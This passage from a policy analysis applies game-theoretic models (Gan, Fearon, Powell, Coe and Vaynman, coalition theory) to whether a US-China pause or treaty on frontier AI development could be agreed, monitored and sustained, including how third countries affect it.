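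The opposite happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where high danger makes racing impossible to sustain. There, a leader that slows down loses some profits but isn't defeated, so it can let its rival catch up. When the first country to break out might win, fear of a race can make a government unwilling to punish a cheater.

The monitoring would also usually fail to catch a cheater in time. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even the most monitoring that either country would accept has only about a 49 percent chance of catching a cheater in time at the start of the pause. If monitoring were increased enough to cut the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent, each country would lose about 5.2 points, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that wanted to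 be nearly certain of catching a cheater would therefore refuse this agreement from the first day.

### Near-equal rivals and cheaper monitoring

The end date depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

| Change to the example | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
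| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | never holds |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research is 0.27 of the leader's, instead of 0.13 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research is 0.42 of the leader's | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind | 4.4 | never holds |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
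| Countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the pause holds until month 31.8 because the model stops there. Gan assumes a planned pause of 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater wouldn't have time to catch up before the pause ended.

Near-equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits fully from the growing stock of chips. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement with such a follower start, but according to Gan's formula for this case, it would last only about five months.

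The follower in the main example is much weaker than China, since its own research is equivalent to what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022. In this model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so China's own research would run at about 0.38 of the American level and the pause would last between 2.5 and 8 months. If the ratio is sixteen to one, as the Institute for Progress estimates for training, China's research would run at 0.25 of the American level and the pause would last a little over 8 months. These estimates assume that both countries use the same share of their chips for research and use them equally well. China may also need more time if it depends on foreign chips.

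Unequal prospects in the race also shorten the pause. If the leader expects 55 percent of strategic control in an open race instead of 50, the pause ends in month 10.8, and at 60 percent it ends in month 2.9. The follower gets less from both the pause and the race but would gain just as much from a successful breakout, so it has a stronger reason to cheat.

In this model, an agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the response window from shrinking. For a long pause, this would probably help more than better monitoring. But a limit on chips would also need the chip-making countries to take part.

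Gan's definition of a decisive breakout is also debatable, because it counts the follower as the winner as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, even if a follower cheats from the start of the pause and overtakes the leader, the leader still develops the most advanced AI first. It restarts at the end of the 36 months and gets there in month 39.6, because it does research much faster. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a military confrontation. If winning means reaching the most advanced AI first, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the pause could last longer.

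The game also leaves out repeated play. Gan solves each review of the agreement separately, so no country holds back now to keep cooperation going later. Repetition might prolong the pause, but by less if both sides know roughly when it will end. If they expect cooperation to fail in month 19, a threat to stop cooperating after that deters neither side in month 18, and the same reasoning may weaken such threats in earlier months.

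### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether real people respond to these incentives, using an online game that 340 participants completed in pairs. Each player represented a company in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did.

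The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

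In groups with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 7. In groups with a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both had always chosen safe development.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Share of unsafe choices after the first round |
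|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Players were somewhat more careful when the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent than when it was 10 percent, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent made no difference, although the researchers had predicted beforehand that it would. Their other prediction, that people who like risk would choose unsafe development more often, also failed. The researchers added the 10 percent group after the first results came in.

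Players' clearest tendency was to copy their rivals. In an analysis without interaction effects, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had chosen it in the previous round. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than retaliation.

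The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were one step ahead had about 26 percent lower odds of choosing unsafe development, but only if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, and this was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. When the analysis didn't let the effect depend on the players' previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers call these results exploratory, so they are better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence that trailing states take more risks.

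Copying can support an agreement, because a player who answers unsafe choices with unsafe choices gives the other a reason to stay safe. But it can also spread unsafe behavior from one player to the other after a single lapse. Pairs in the experiment chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when it was very costly for both.

The experiment resembles a US-China race only loosely. The risk fell on the winner alone, while an AI catastrophe might hurt both countries, and that shared danger makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Players couldn't talk or make an agreement, but they saw each other's choices after every round, so nobody could cheat in secret. Two governments that learned about each other's programs months late would have less reason to trust a safe choice than these players did.

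## Whether the two powers can agree on terms

Before the United States and China could keep an agreement on AI, they would have to choose one from many possible limits, and they would disagree about which is best. Models of repeated play assume that the two governments have already made this choice. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly all cooperation between states begins with a dispute of this kind. He also shows that patience, which helps governments keep an agreement, gives them a reason to delay making one.

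### Holding out for the better deal

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favors a different one. They hold out until one accepts the other's preferred deal, and then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under that deal.

Suppose the favored side gets w points a year, the other side gets l, and delay yields nothing. A government that gives in today gets l points a year from now on. If it waits another year, it loses about l points, but the other side may give in first. Winning would add w − l points a year, which is worth (w − l)/r today if the government discounts the future at a rate of r. Waiting is worth exactly what it costs if the other side gives in at a yearly rate of

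r × l/(w − l)

In the equilibrium with delay, both sides give in at this rate, so neither can do better by giving in sooner or later.

With r = 5 percent, w = 3 and l = 2, the prize for winning is 20 points and each government loses 2 points for each year it waits, so each gives in at a rate of 10 percent a year. The combined rate is 20 percent a year, so the average delay is five years. If the deals are worth 2.6 and 2.4 instead, the prize is only 4 points, each government gives in at a rate of 60 percent a year, and the average delay is about ten months.

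Fearon's formula gives the same answers. He places the two deals, x and y, on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds the yearly costs that each state bears while there is no deal, c₁ and c₂. The average delay is then

(x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))

In the first example, x = 1, y = 0 and both costs equal 2, so the formula gives 5 years. In the second, x = 0.6 and y = 0.4 with the same costs, and the formula gives 0.83 years.

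On average, the losses from holding out cancel the gain from winning better terms. In the first example, each government can expect 40 points in total, the same as if it had accepted the worse deal on the first day. Together they lose a fifth of the agreement's value.

This is the slowest outcome in the model. In other equilibria, one side is likely to give in at once, and Fearon doesn't claim that every negotiation will drag on. In his example, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and both leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 percent of the time.

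Trade negotiators have often behaved this way. In the Kennedy Round of GATT talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, governments let three such deadlines pass while Washington and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

### When the race might end

The 5 percent discount rate assumes that the race will continue indefinitely. If one side might win soon, both governments have less reason to hold out for a better deal, because they would have less time to benefit from it. But a short future also makes cheating more attractive.

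The next table shows both effects for the deals worth 3 and 2, assuming that a cheater gets 4 points a year until its rival responds six months later and that cooperation then ends for good. In that case, the side with the worse deal will comply only if its discount factor over six months is at least 1/2.

| Chance that the race ends within six months | Discount factor over six months | Does the side with the worse deal comply? | Average time until one side gives in, if the race lasts |
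|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | yes | 5 years |
| 5% | 0.93 | yes | 20 months |
| 25% | 0.73 | yes | 5 months |
| 50% | 0.49 | no | nothing to hold out for |

In the last row, neither government's favorite deal would last, because the other would cheat. A compromise worth 2.5 points to each would still hold, since it needs a discount factor of only 0.375. Fearon's condition for enforcement also implies that lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce than even ones. A moderate chance that the race ends soon could therefore help the two governments agree, both by giving them more to lose from delay and by ruling out the most one-sided terms.

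The weakest assumption in Fearon's model is that there are only two possible deals. A cap on training runs could be set at any level, and Fearon concedes that if states can propose any compromise and know each other's preferences, standard models predict immediate agreement. He defends the model by arguing that governments often struggle to produce new offers, because each one needs support from ministries and interest groups.

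Delay can also come from not knowing how badly the other side needs a deal. In another version of the model, each state knows only how much it would itself lose without an agreement, and the state that would lose less holds out longer and wins. Fearon's equations put the average delay at about 0.31/r, where r is the discount rate, or about six years at a rate of 5 percent. He reports about 1/r, or more than twenty years, but that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given in, and the talks end when the less stubborn one gives in. His main conclusion holds, since the delay still grows as states become more patient.

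### What a veto costs

In negotiations among many states, a state that holds out too long risks being excluded from the deal. Fearon describes how France and Germany raised the prospect of a separate free trade area when talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled. The risk of exclusion, he notes, works much like a higher discount rate. If each side in the first example faced an extra 10 percent chance each year of losing its place in the deal, its effective discount rate would be 15 percent, and the average delay would fall from five years to twenty months.

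The United States and China can each hold out for better terms without fear that the other will sign with somebody else. An agreement between Washington and Europe wouldn't restrain China, and Beijing has no substitute for Washington. Each country's power to block an agreement makes terms harder to settle. It helps with enforcement, though, because either country's exit ends the agreement for both.

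Two rivals may still share an interest in reaching a deal quickly. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. If Washington and Beijing worried about other countries catching up, delay would hurt both of them more, and they would have less reason to hold out for better terms.

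### A freeze or an equal limit

The most obvious dispute between a leader and a follower is over what counts as equal treatment. A freeze would stop each country where it is and preserve the leader's advantage, while parity would allow both to reach the same level, letting the follower catch up. If both countries prefer either arrangement to racing, they face Fearon's bargaining problem, with the United States favoring the freeze and China favoring parity.

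A single cap on training runs is a form of parity, although it looks neutral. By Epoch AI's estimates, a cap at the level of xAI's Grok 4 would stop American companies from training anything larger, while Moonshot could still do a training run about 86 times as large as Kimi K2.5's. A much lower cap would restrain both, but American companies would give up more.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in SALT I, the arms talks that ended in 1972. According to Fearon, the main obstacles were how many anti-missile systems each side could have and where, which missiles would count, and what the relative levels would be. The agreement on offensive missiles left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. Washington could accept unequal limits because it was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile and in bombers, which the agreement didn't limit.

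Governments can sign an arms control agreement while seeking an advantage over the other side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of the two SALT I agreements.

A trade of this kind would be harder in AI because the United States has both more computing power and the best models. China would probably want something from outside the agreement in return for accepting a freeze, such as looser export controls on chips. But more chips would help China close the gap that the freeze was supposed to preserve.

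The leading country may also expect its position to improve with time. Fearon quotes a memo from June 1955 in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military output forever, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished." Current American officials talk in similar terms. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying "We must stay ahead" in the race for "SI" (superintelligence, the administration's name for AI), and Trump saying that "whoever wins SI wins."

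These statements have two possible explanations. Washington may want a deal but expect better terms later, as Fearon thinks Dulles did. Or it may prefer racing to any deal China would accept, which would be a deadlock. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose work Fearon discusses, took the second view of most American officials in the 1950s. In both cases a government refuses every offer, so its refusals alone don't show which explanation is right. A leading state that was only holding out would eventually accept a deal if its lead or its patience shrank.

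### Expected shifts in power

Bargaining can also fail when both sides know everything about each other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) studies states that expect the balance of power to change. The rising state may promise to share the benefits later, but once it is strong it will want better terms. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

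Powell's condition covers any wasteful way of locking in an advantage, including coups and civil wars. A race for a decisive lead in AI fits it reasonably well. Suppose the two countries have 1 point a year to divide, and a race would destroy 10 percent of it. Each country has a 50 percent chance of winning a race now, but one expects its chance to rise to 70 percent.

- If the declining country races now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 points a year.
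- If it waits, the rising country could expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 points a year from racing and would demand at least that much in any deal. The declining country would be left with at most 0.37.

The declining country therefore races. If a race destroyed 25 percent of the value instead, the country would get 0.375 points a year by racing now and up to 0.475 by waiting, so a deal would be possible. For very patient countries, bargaining fails when the rival's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that a race destroys. This threshold is 11 percentage points if d is 10 percent and 33 points if d is 25 percent. The more dangerous both governments believe a race to be, the larger the shift that an agreement can survive.

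It's unclear which country is rising. If Chinese developers keep learning from American models and China makes more of its own chips, the United States has reason to lock in its lead early. If advanced AI speeds up AI research, the leader may extend its lead, and China has reason to act before it is too late. Each government could believe that it is declining, which would make a bargain harder to reach than if they agreed on who is rising.

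Gradual shifts in power are less likely to cause war. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which states bargain over things that bring power, such as the Golan Heights. Each concession strengthens the other side for the next negotiation, yet the states never fight if power changes smoothly. The weaker side keeps making small concessions because each one is better for it than war. Fighting becomes likely only when a small concession produces a large jump in power.

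Limits on data centers suit this kind of bargaining. Companies take months to build a large site and fill it with chips, and a rival can respond at each stage. The shifts aren't small, because the stock of chips is growing fast, but an agreement can slow them by limiting new chips in both countries. It could also relax export controls over many shipments, each of which Washington could stop.

Model weights, by contrast, can be copied in hours. If a country that trailed by seven months stole the weights of the best American model, it would have a frontier model. It would still need chips to run many copies and researchers to improve on them, so theft wouldn't transfer the whole advantage. But the loss would happen in one day, and a schedule of concessions couldn't spread it out. A leading country that expected its weights to leak would have little faith in an agreement whose terms depended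 on its lead.

Powell's argument is a weaker objection to a pause in AI development than to a treaty that lets development continue. If the pause works, it prevents much of the shift in power that would make the declining country refuse a deal. The problem returns when the pause ends or its terms come up for renewal, because both governments will then compare their prospects again.

### Inspections that reveal too much

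Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle similar to Powell's. Arming costs both sides money, so two rivals should prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power and saves the expense, yet they rarely make one. Fear of cheating alone doesn't seem to explain this, because a state can always remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors may learn things that would help the other side in a war or an arms race.

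In the model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to be sure that it doesn't. A deal needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, which sets a minimum level of openness. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

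If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, even if a cheater could arm quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of the cheating at once and be no worse off than if there had been no deal. The short response windows that undermine cooperation in models of AI competition therefore matter because monitoring is imperfect or expensive. Coe and Vaynman treat the direct cost of inspectors as negligible, whereas in Gan's model the cost of monitoring is the main reason a pause eventually fails. The largest part of that cost is probably lost secrets.

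Their historical cases fit the model well:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards. They didn't limit air or ground forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in stock.
- Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. In between, satellites had become good enough to count missile silos without inspectors on the ground.
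- Talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1980 with an American proposal for inspections "anytime anywhere." American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept this themselves. The treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a production site that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Fearon accepts that satellites made serious talks possible, but thinks that in the 1950s the terms were a bigger obstacle than monitoring, because officials such as Dulles expected to do better by waiting. Coe and Vaynman reply to arguments of this type that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it by agreement and spend less. This reply is incomplete, because the other side has to agree to be inferior. Both accounts agree that for SALT I the superpowers first had to be able to count each other's missiles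 and then settle how many each could keep.

### Data centers, training runs and weights

Coe and Vaynman, writing about weapons, explain that a limit is harder to monitor safely if the restricted item is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to civilian products. It is also harder if the sites hold other secrets or the state is generally closed. The main things that an AI agreement might restrict differ greatly on these criteria.

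| What the agreement limits | What a rival can learn without inspectors | What inspectors might learn besides compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of large data centers | Size and power supply, from satellite images | Weak points in the site, and who uses it |
| Size of training runs | Very little | Training methods, customers' data and perhaps the weights |
| Copies of model weights | Almost nothing | The contents of any computer they search |

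Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be much easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons. Large data centers are the closest thing in AI to warships. A limit on their number or electricity use might need few inspectors, though it would miss smaller sites and wouldn't show what the chips were doing. A cap on training runs requires information from inside the data centers. Model weights are harder still to limit because, like cyber weapons, they are easy to copy and hide.

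The United States and China have different secrets to protect. Private companies own most of the big American data centers, and the country is fairly open, which should make inspections less dangerous. But those companies also have the most valuable AI research, and an inspector who learned how an American laboratory trains its models could help China catch up. The Chinese state is more secretive, and inspectors might discover how many chips the country really has, including smuggled ones, or what the military uses them for. Beijing might accept limits on commercial data centers but refuse access to military ones, which would leave the most worrying sites unchecked.

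Aarne and Petrie's proposed processor for AI chips might get around this, much as the sensor in the missile treaty did, if it could prove, without revealing the data or the weights, that no training run had exceeded the cap. It would have to resist tampering by the government that controlled the chips, and both countries would have to trust its design. The Soviet Union and the United States took about seven years to agree on how to inspect intermediate-range missiles, which hardly changed during that time. AI chips and training methods would change much more over a similar period.

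### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up the channel for reporting serious incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value."

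The military pledge appeared in no written statement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account of the meeting, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control." His words could cover the military pledge but don't repeat it. The presidents also disagreed about wider rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI.

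Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its rules on the chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centers. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The two countries were therefore discussing safety while the United States was trying to slow China down. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of November 28, neither country had said how anyone would monitor compliance with the military pledge.

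The depth of these agreements depends on what each country would have done without them. None of them limits the size of training runs, the number of chips or the speed of development, so they have no depth as restraints on frontier AI. Bessent called the race and the military pledge "two very different" matters and said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition."

The pledge might have some depth if either military had planned to let AI launch major attacks alone. There is no public evidence that either had, and presidents have their own reasons to keep that decision in human hands. The pledge also hasn't visibly changed American plans. On September 30, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. The command could comply with the pledge as Bessent described it, since nobody has defined a major military action or said how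 much human involvement is enough.

The incident channel probably goes a little further, because without it neither government would be likely to report its own failures honestly to the other. But each can decide what to report, and neither has to stop whatever caused an incident.

Fearon's model predicts vague agreements when governments don't believe they could enforce a precise one. If they think monitoring is impossible, they have no reason to bargain hard over terms, but may still sign something for political purposes. The record of 2026 fits this prediction, although the record would look much the same if Washington preferred to race regardless of the terms.

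The chip rules could either speed up or delay an agreement. They make going without one worse for China, which in Fearon's model weakens its position and might lead it to accept a freeze sooner. By slowing China's progress, they also give Washington less reason to fear being overtaken during talks. But if Washington expects the controls to widen its lead, it has good reason to wait before offering to relax them.

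## What lesser AI powers do to a two-power agreement

If the United States and China agreed on terms and kept to them, other countries could still weaken the result in three ways.

- **Free-riding:** outsiders enjoy the safety that the two powers' restraint provides, without holding back themselves.
- **Leakage:** outsiders speed up because the two powers slow down.
- **Catch-up:** an outsider keeps going until it reaches the dangerous level itself.

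Free-riding keeps an agreement narrow, leakage makes it shallower, and catch-up limits how long it can last.

### Two large countries and twenty small ones

Writers on AI governance often use "middle powers" to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers twenty of them, so suppose there are two large powers and twenty small states.

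Each power gets 10 points for every unit of restraint by any country and loses q²/2 points for q units of its own restraint. Each small state gets 1 point for every unit of restraint by any country and loses 5q² points for q units of its own. A small state loses more from the same amount of restraint because its AI industry is smaller.

| | No agreement | Treaty between the two powers | Treaty between the two powers and one small state | Full cooperation |
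|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint per power | 10 | 20 | 21 | 40 |
| Restraint per small state | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 for the member, 0.1 for the others | 4 |
| Points per power | 170 | 220 | 239.5 | 800 |
| Points per small state | 21.95 | 41.95 | 23.95 for the member, 45.95 for the others | 80 |
| Share of possible gain | 0% | 21% | 25% | 100% |

The two-power treaty is stable because a power that left would fall from 220 points to 170. The treaty achieves about 21 percent of the possible gain. In a world of twenty-two equal countries, the best stable coalition has three members and achieves about 2.5 percent.

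A small state does better outside the agreement. If it joined, it would have to restrain itself by 2.1 units instead of its usual 0.1, an added burden of 22 points. Total restraint would rise by only 4 units, 2 of them its own. Overall, its payoff would fall from about 42 to about 24.

The treaty stays narrow, but the small states' absence doesn't make it shallower. Each power chooses 20 units, which is best for the pair whether there are twenty outsiders or none.

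The small states account for most of the missing 79 percent, because full cooperation would need 4 units from each of them. The rest is missing because the two powers ignore the benefits of their restraint to outsiders.

This probably exaggerates what outsiders withhold in AI, since few of them have much frontier development to give up. If the small states had no frontier development, the two powers would achieve 56 percent of the possible gain on their own. Outsiders' laws also have limited reach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* notes that a developer can sell the same trained model in every market and change only its documentation, such as risk assessments.

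### What models of unequal countries find

*Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) studies treaties among unequal countries in a more general model, with two types of country and payoffs much like those above. Without side payments, inequality hardly changes how many countries cooperate, and normally only countries of the same type join the same treaty. The exception is a treaty between one country of each type, which can be stable if the two suffer similar damage from pollution.

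That exception matters for the United States and China, which may not value restraint equally. Suppose that q units of restraint cost either country q²/2 points, and that one country gets b points per unit of restraint while the other gets B. If their treaty requires the jointly best level, the first country gains b² − B²/2 points by staying. It therefore leaves if the other values restraint more than about 1.41 times as much as it does.

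With values of 10 and 5, for example, the jointly best level is 15 units each. The less concerned country gets 37.5 points under that treaty and 62.5 without it, so it refuses. If the treaty required only 12 units from it and still required 15 from the other country, it would get 63 points and sign. That treaty would keep about 93 percent of the possible gain.

A US-China treaty can therefore survive without side payments even if one country is much less concerned than the other, as long as the treaty lets that country do less. A freeze or an equal cap might not allow that.

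Inequality between countries can also produce large treaties, but these may achieve little. Pavlova and de Zeeuw find that large coalitions can be stable without side payments if countries differ both in how much they benefit from emissions and in how much damage they suffer. These coalitions have to include countries that benefit a lot and suffer little, and including them brings only small gains because they contribute hardly anything. An AI treaty might likewise look broad because many governments that saw little danger in AI had signed it.

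Sakamoto (2011), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements among Asymmetric Countries and Welfare*, shows that a larger treaty can do less good than a smaller one. In this model, each country either cuts pollution or doesn't. Every country gains 1 point for each country that cuts, and a country that cuts loses a number of points that can differ by country. In a world of fourteen countries, a stable treaty among six that each lose 4 to 6 points by cutting produces a net total of 50 points, while a stable treaty among eight that each lose 8 points produces 48.

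In the same model, the most reluctant members, those with the highest costs, can keep others from leaving a treaty. Members vote on whether to go ahead, and one refusal cancels the treaty. A country with a cost of 4.6 votes yes only if the treaty has at least five members. Among six countries with costs of 1.2, 2.1, 2.8, 3, 4.2 and 4.6, treaties of either three or five members can be stable. The five-member treaty includes the two most reluctant countries, and none of the other three can leave and free-ride, because those two would then cancel the treaty.

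If the United States and China were the reluctant pair, they could bring certain other countries in by refusing to go ahead without them. That threat would be hard to believe in the example with twenty small states, where the two powers do well by themselves. It would be more credible if one outsider could ruin the agreement.

Li, Fujita and Zhang (2024) also find that differences in the cost of cutting pollution hardly change the size of a treaty but increase its relative gains. Similarly, the two-power example has fewer members than the best treaty among equal countries but achieves about eight times the share of the possible gain.

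### When restraint moves development elsewhere

In climate policy, leakage happens partly through prices. If one group of countries burns less coal and oil, these fuels get cheaper and other countries burn more.

If each unit of restraint by the two powers causes a fraction L of a unit of extra development elsewhere, it reduces total development by only 1 − L units. The best level of restraint for the pair then falls from 20 units each to 20 × (1 − L).

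| Leakage (L) | Restraint per power | Combined effect of the two powers' restraint, after leakage | Each power's gain from staying in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 10% | 18 | 32.4 | 40.5 |
| 25% | 15 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 75% | 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Depth falls in proportion to leakage, but the treaty's benefits fall faster, because the two powers hold back less and each unit of restraint achieves less. With leakage of 50 percent, the two powers hold back half as much and gain a quarter as much. Neither has a reason to leave as long as leakage is below 100 percent, but they may not think a small gain is worth the trouble of negotiating and inspecting.

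No one knows how large L would be for AI. Chips are one likely channel for leakage. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States and China have received about 82 percent of new AI computing power since 2022. If both stopped adding chips and a tenth of that supply were sold to other countries instead, those countries together would receive about 46 percent more than before. Leakage that is small relative to the two powers' supply could therefore be large for the countries trying to catch up.

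Barnett warns that AI researchers might also relocate to states that are hard to monitor or refuse to cooperate. But he notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret program without being noticed. Leakage could begin before an agreement, since a government expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips.

If outsiders progress mainly by learning from the leaders, as the follower in Gan's main example does, they will instead slow down when the leaders do. L could then be negative, and the two powers would want to restrain themselves by more than 20 units each.

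*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) offers some evidence on how developers catch up. A developer's new model tends to improve most on the kinds of task where the developer trailed its best rival. For each point by which it trailed, it gained about 0.48 points more. The gaps between the leading model and those ranked 10th, 20th and 50th have also narrowed.

The study finds that developers catch up particularly where they are weak themselves, not simply where a rival is unusually strong, so the pattern doesn't show that weaker developers learn from the leaders. They may just be picking up easy gains, which would still be available if the leaders paused. Part of the pattern could also be chance, because a model that did badly on one test by bad luck will probably do better on the next. So it's risky to count on outsiders slowing down if the leaders do.

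### An outsider that is twelve months behind

Gan's catch-up formula was written for a leader and one follower, but it also applies to two paused powers and a third country. If the third country is twelve months behind and was keeping pace before the pause, the time it needs to reach the frozen frontier depends on how much of its progress came from learning from the leaders.

- If none of it did, the country arrives after 12 months.
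- If half of it did, it arrives after about 17 months.
- If four-fifths of it did, it arrives after about 24 months.

The last case fits the guess of a couple of years in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

The two powers can still pause completely, but the outsider limits how long the pause can last. They could also choose a shallower agreement that lasts longer. In the last case, the outsider's own research runs at a fifth of the leaders' old pace. If the leaders slowed to 10 percent of their old pace, the outsider would overtake them after about 33 months, and at 15 percent after about 42. At 20 percent or more, it would never overtake them. The outsider would therefore also limit the depth of a permanent agreement, because the two powers would have to keep moving at least as fast as its own research.

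The formula holds the outsider's research speed constant, but the outsider would probably keep adding chips. Gan has another formula for a country that learns nothing from the leaders and relies on its own growing computing power. This second formula gives the following times for a country that is twelve months behind and spends the same share of its chips on research as the leader did before the pause.

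| Outsider's computing power, relative to the leader's | Months to reach the frozen frontier |
|---|---|
| Equal | 7 |
| One quarter | 12 |
| One sixteenth | 19 |
| One hundredth | 31 |
| One thousandth | 49 |

These times would be shorter if the outsider also learned from the leaders' existing models.

In Gan's main example, the agreement between the two leading countries fails in month 18.9, before any outsider with less than about a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would arrive. The agreement fails even sooner if the follower is as strong as China probably is. The two powers' distrust of each other would therefore usually end a pause before a third country did. If monitoring got much cheaper, a pause could last long enough for outsiders to arrive, so they would matter more.

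An approaching outsider could also weaken the bargain between the two powers, since threats deter less when both sides know when cooperation will end. But they are unlikely to know the date. If the wait is uncertain and averages 24 months, the chance of arrival in any six months is about 22 percent. With the discount rate used earlier, the discount factor for a six-month round is about 0.76, well above the 0.5 that two countries need for full restraint. It would fall below 0.5 only if the average wait were less than about nine months.

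The two powers could also slow the outsider down. In the constant-speed model, if four-fifths of the outsider's progress came from the leaders, cutting its own research speed by 10 percent would delay it by a little over a month. The same cut to the rate at which it learns from the leaders would delay it by about as much. Limits on chip sales would slow its own research, and better security around model weights and research would slow its learning from the leaders. These measures would also give the outsider a grievance against the agreement.

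### Dangers that add up and dangers that need only one country

How much a country outside the agreement matters depends on the danger. Some dangers grow with the total amount of AI development or use, so restraint by the two largest developers removes much of the problem even if nobody else joins. Others are what economists call weakest-link problems, in which a single country can cause the disaster.

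*An International Agreement* lists several large-scale risks, which the table sorts in this way. The treaty's drafters don't make this distinction themselves.

| Danger | What it mainly depends on | Effect of a two-power agreement if others continue |
|---|---|---|
| Economic disruption from rapid automation | How much advanced AI companies use worldwide | Reduces it |
| One great power gaining the ability to disarm another | The gap between the leading powers | Removes most of it, until a third power gets close |
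| A government using AI to control its own people | That government's choices | Little, except that the tools improve more slowly |
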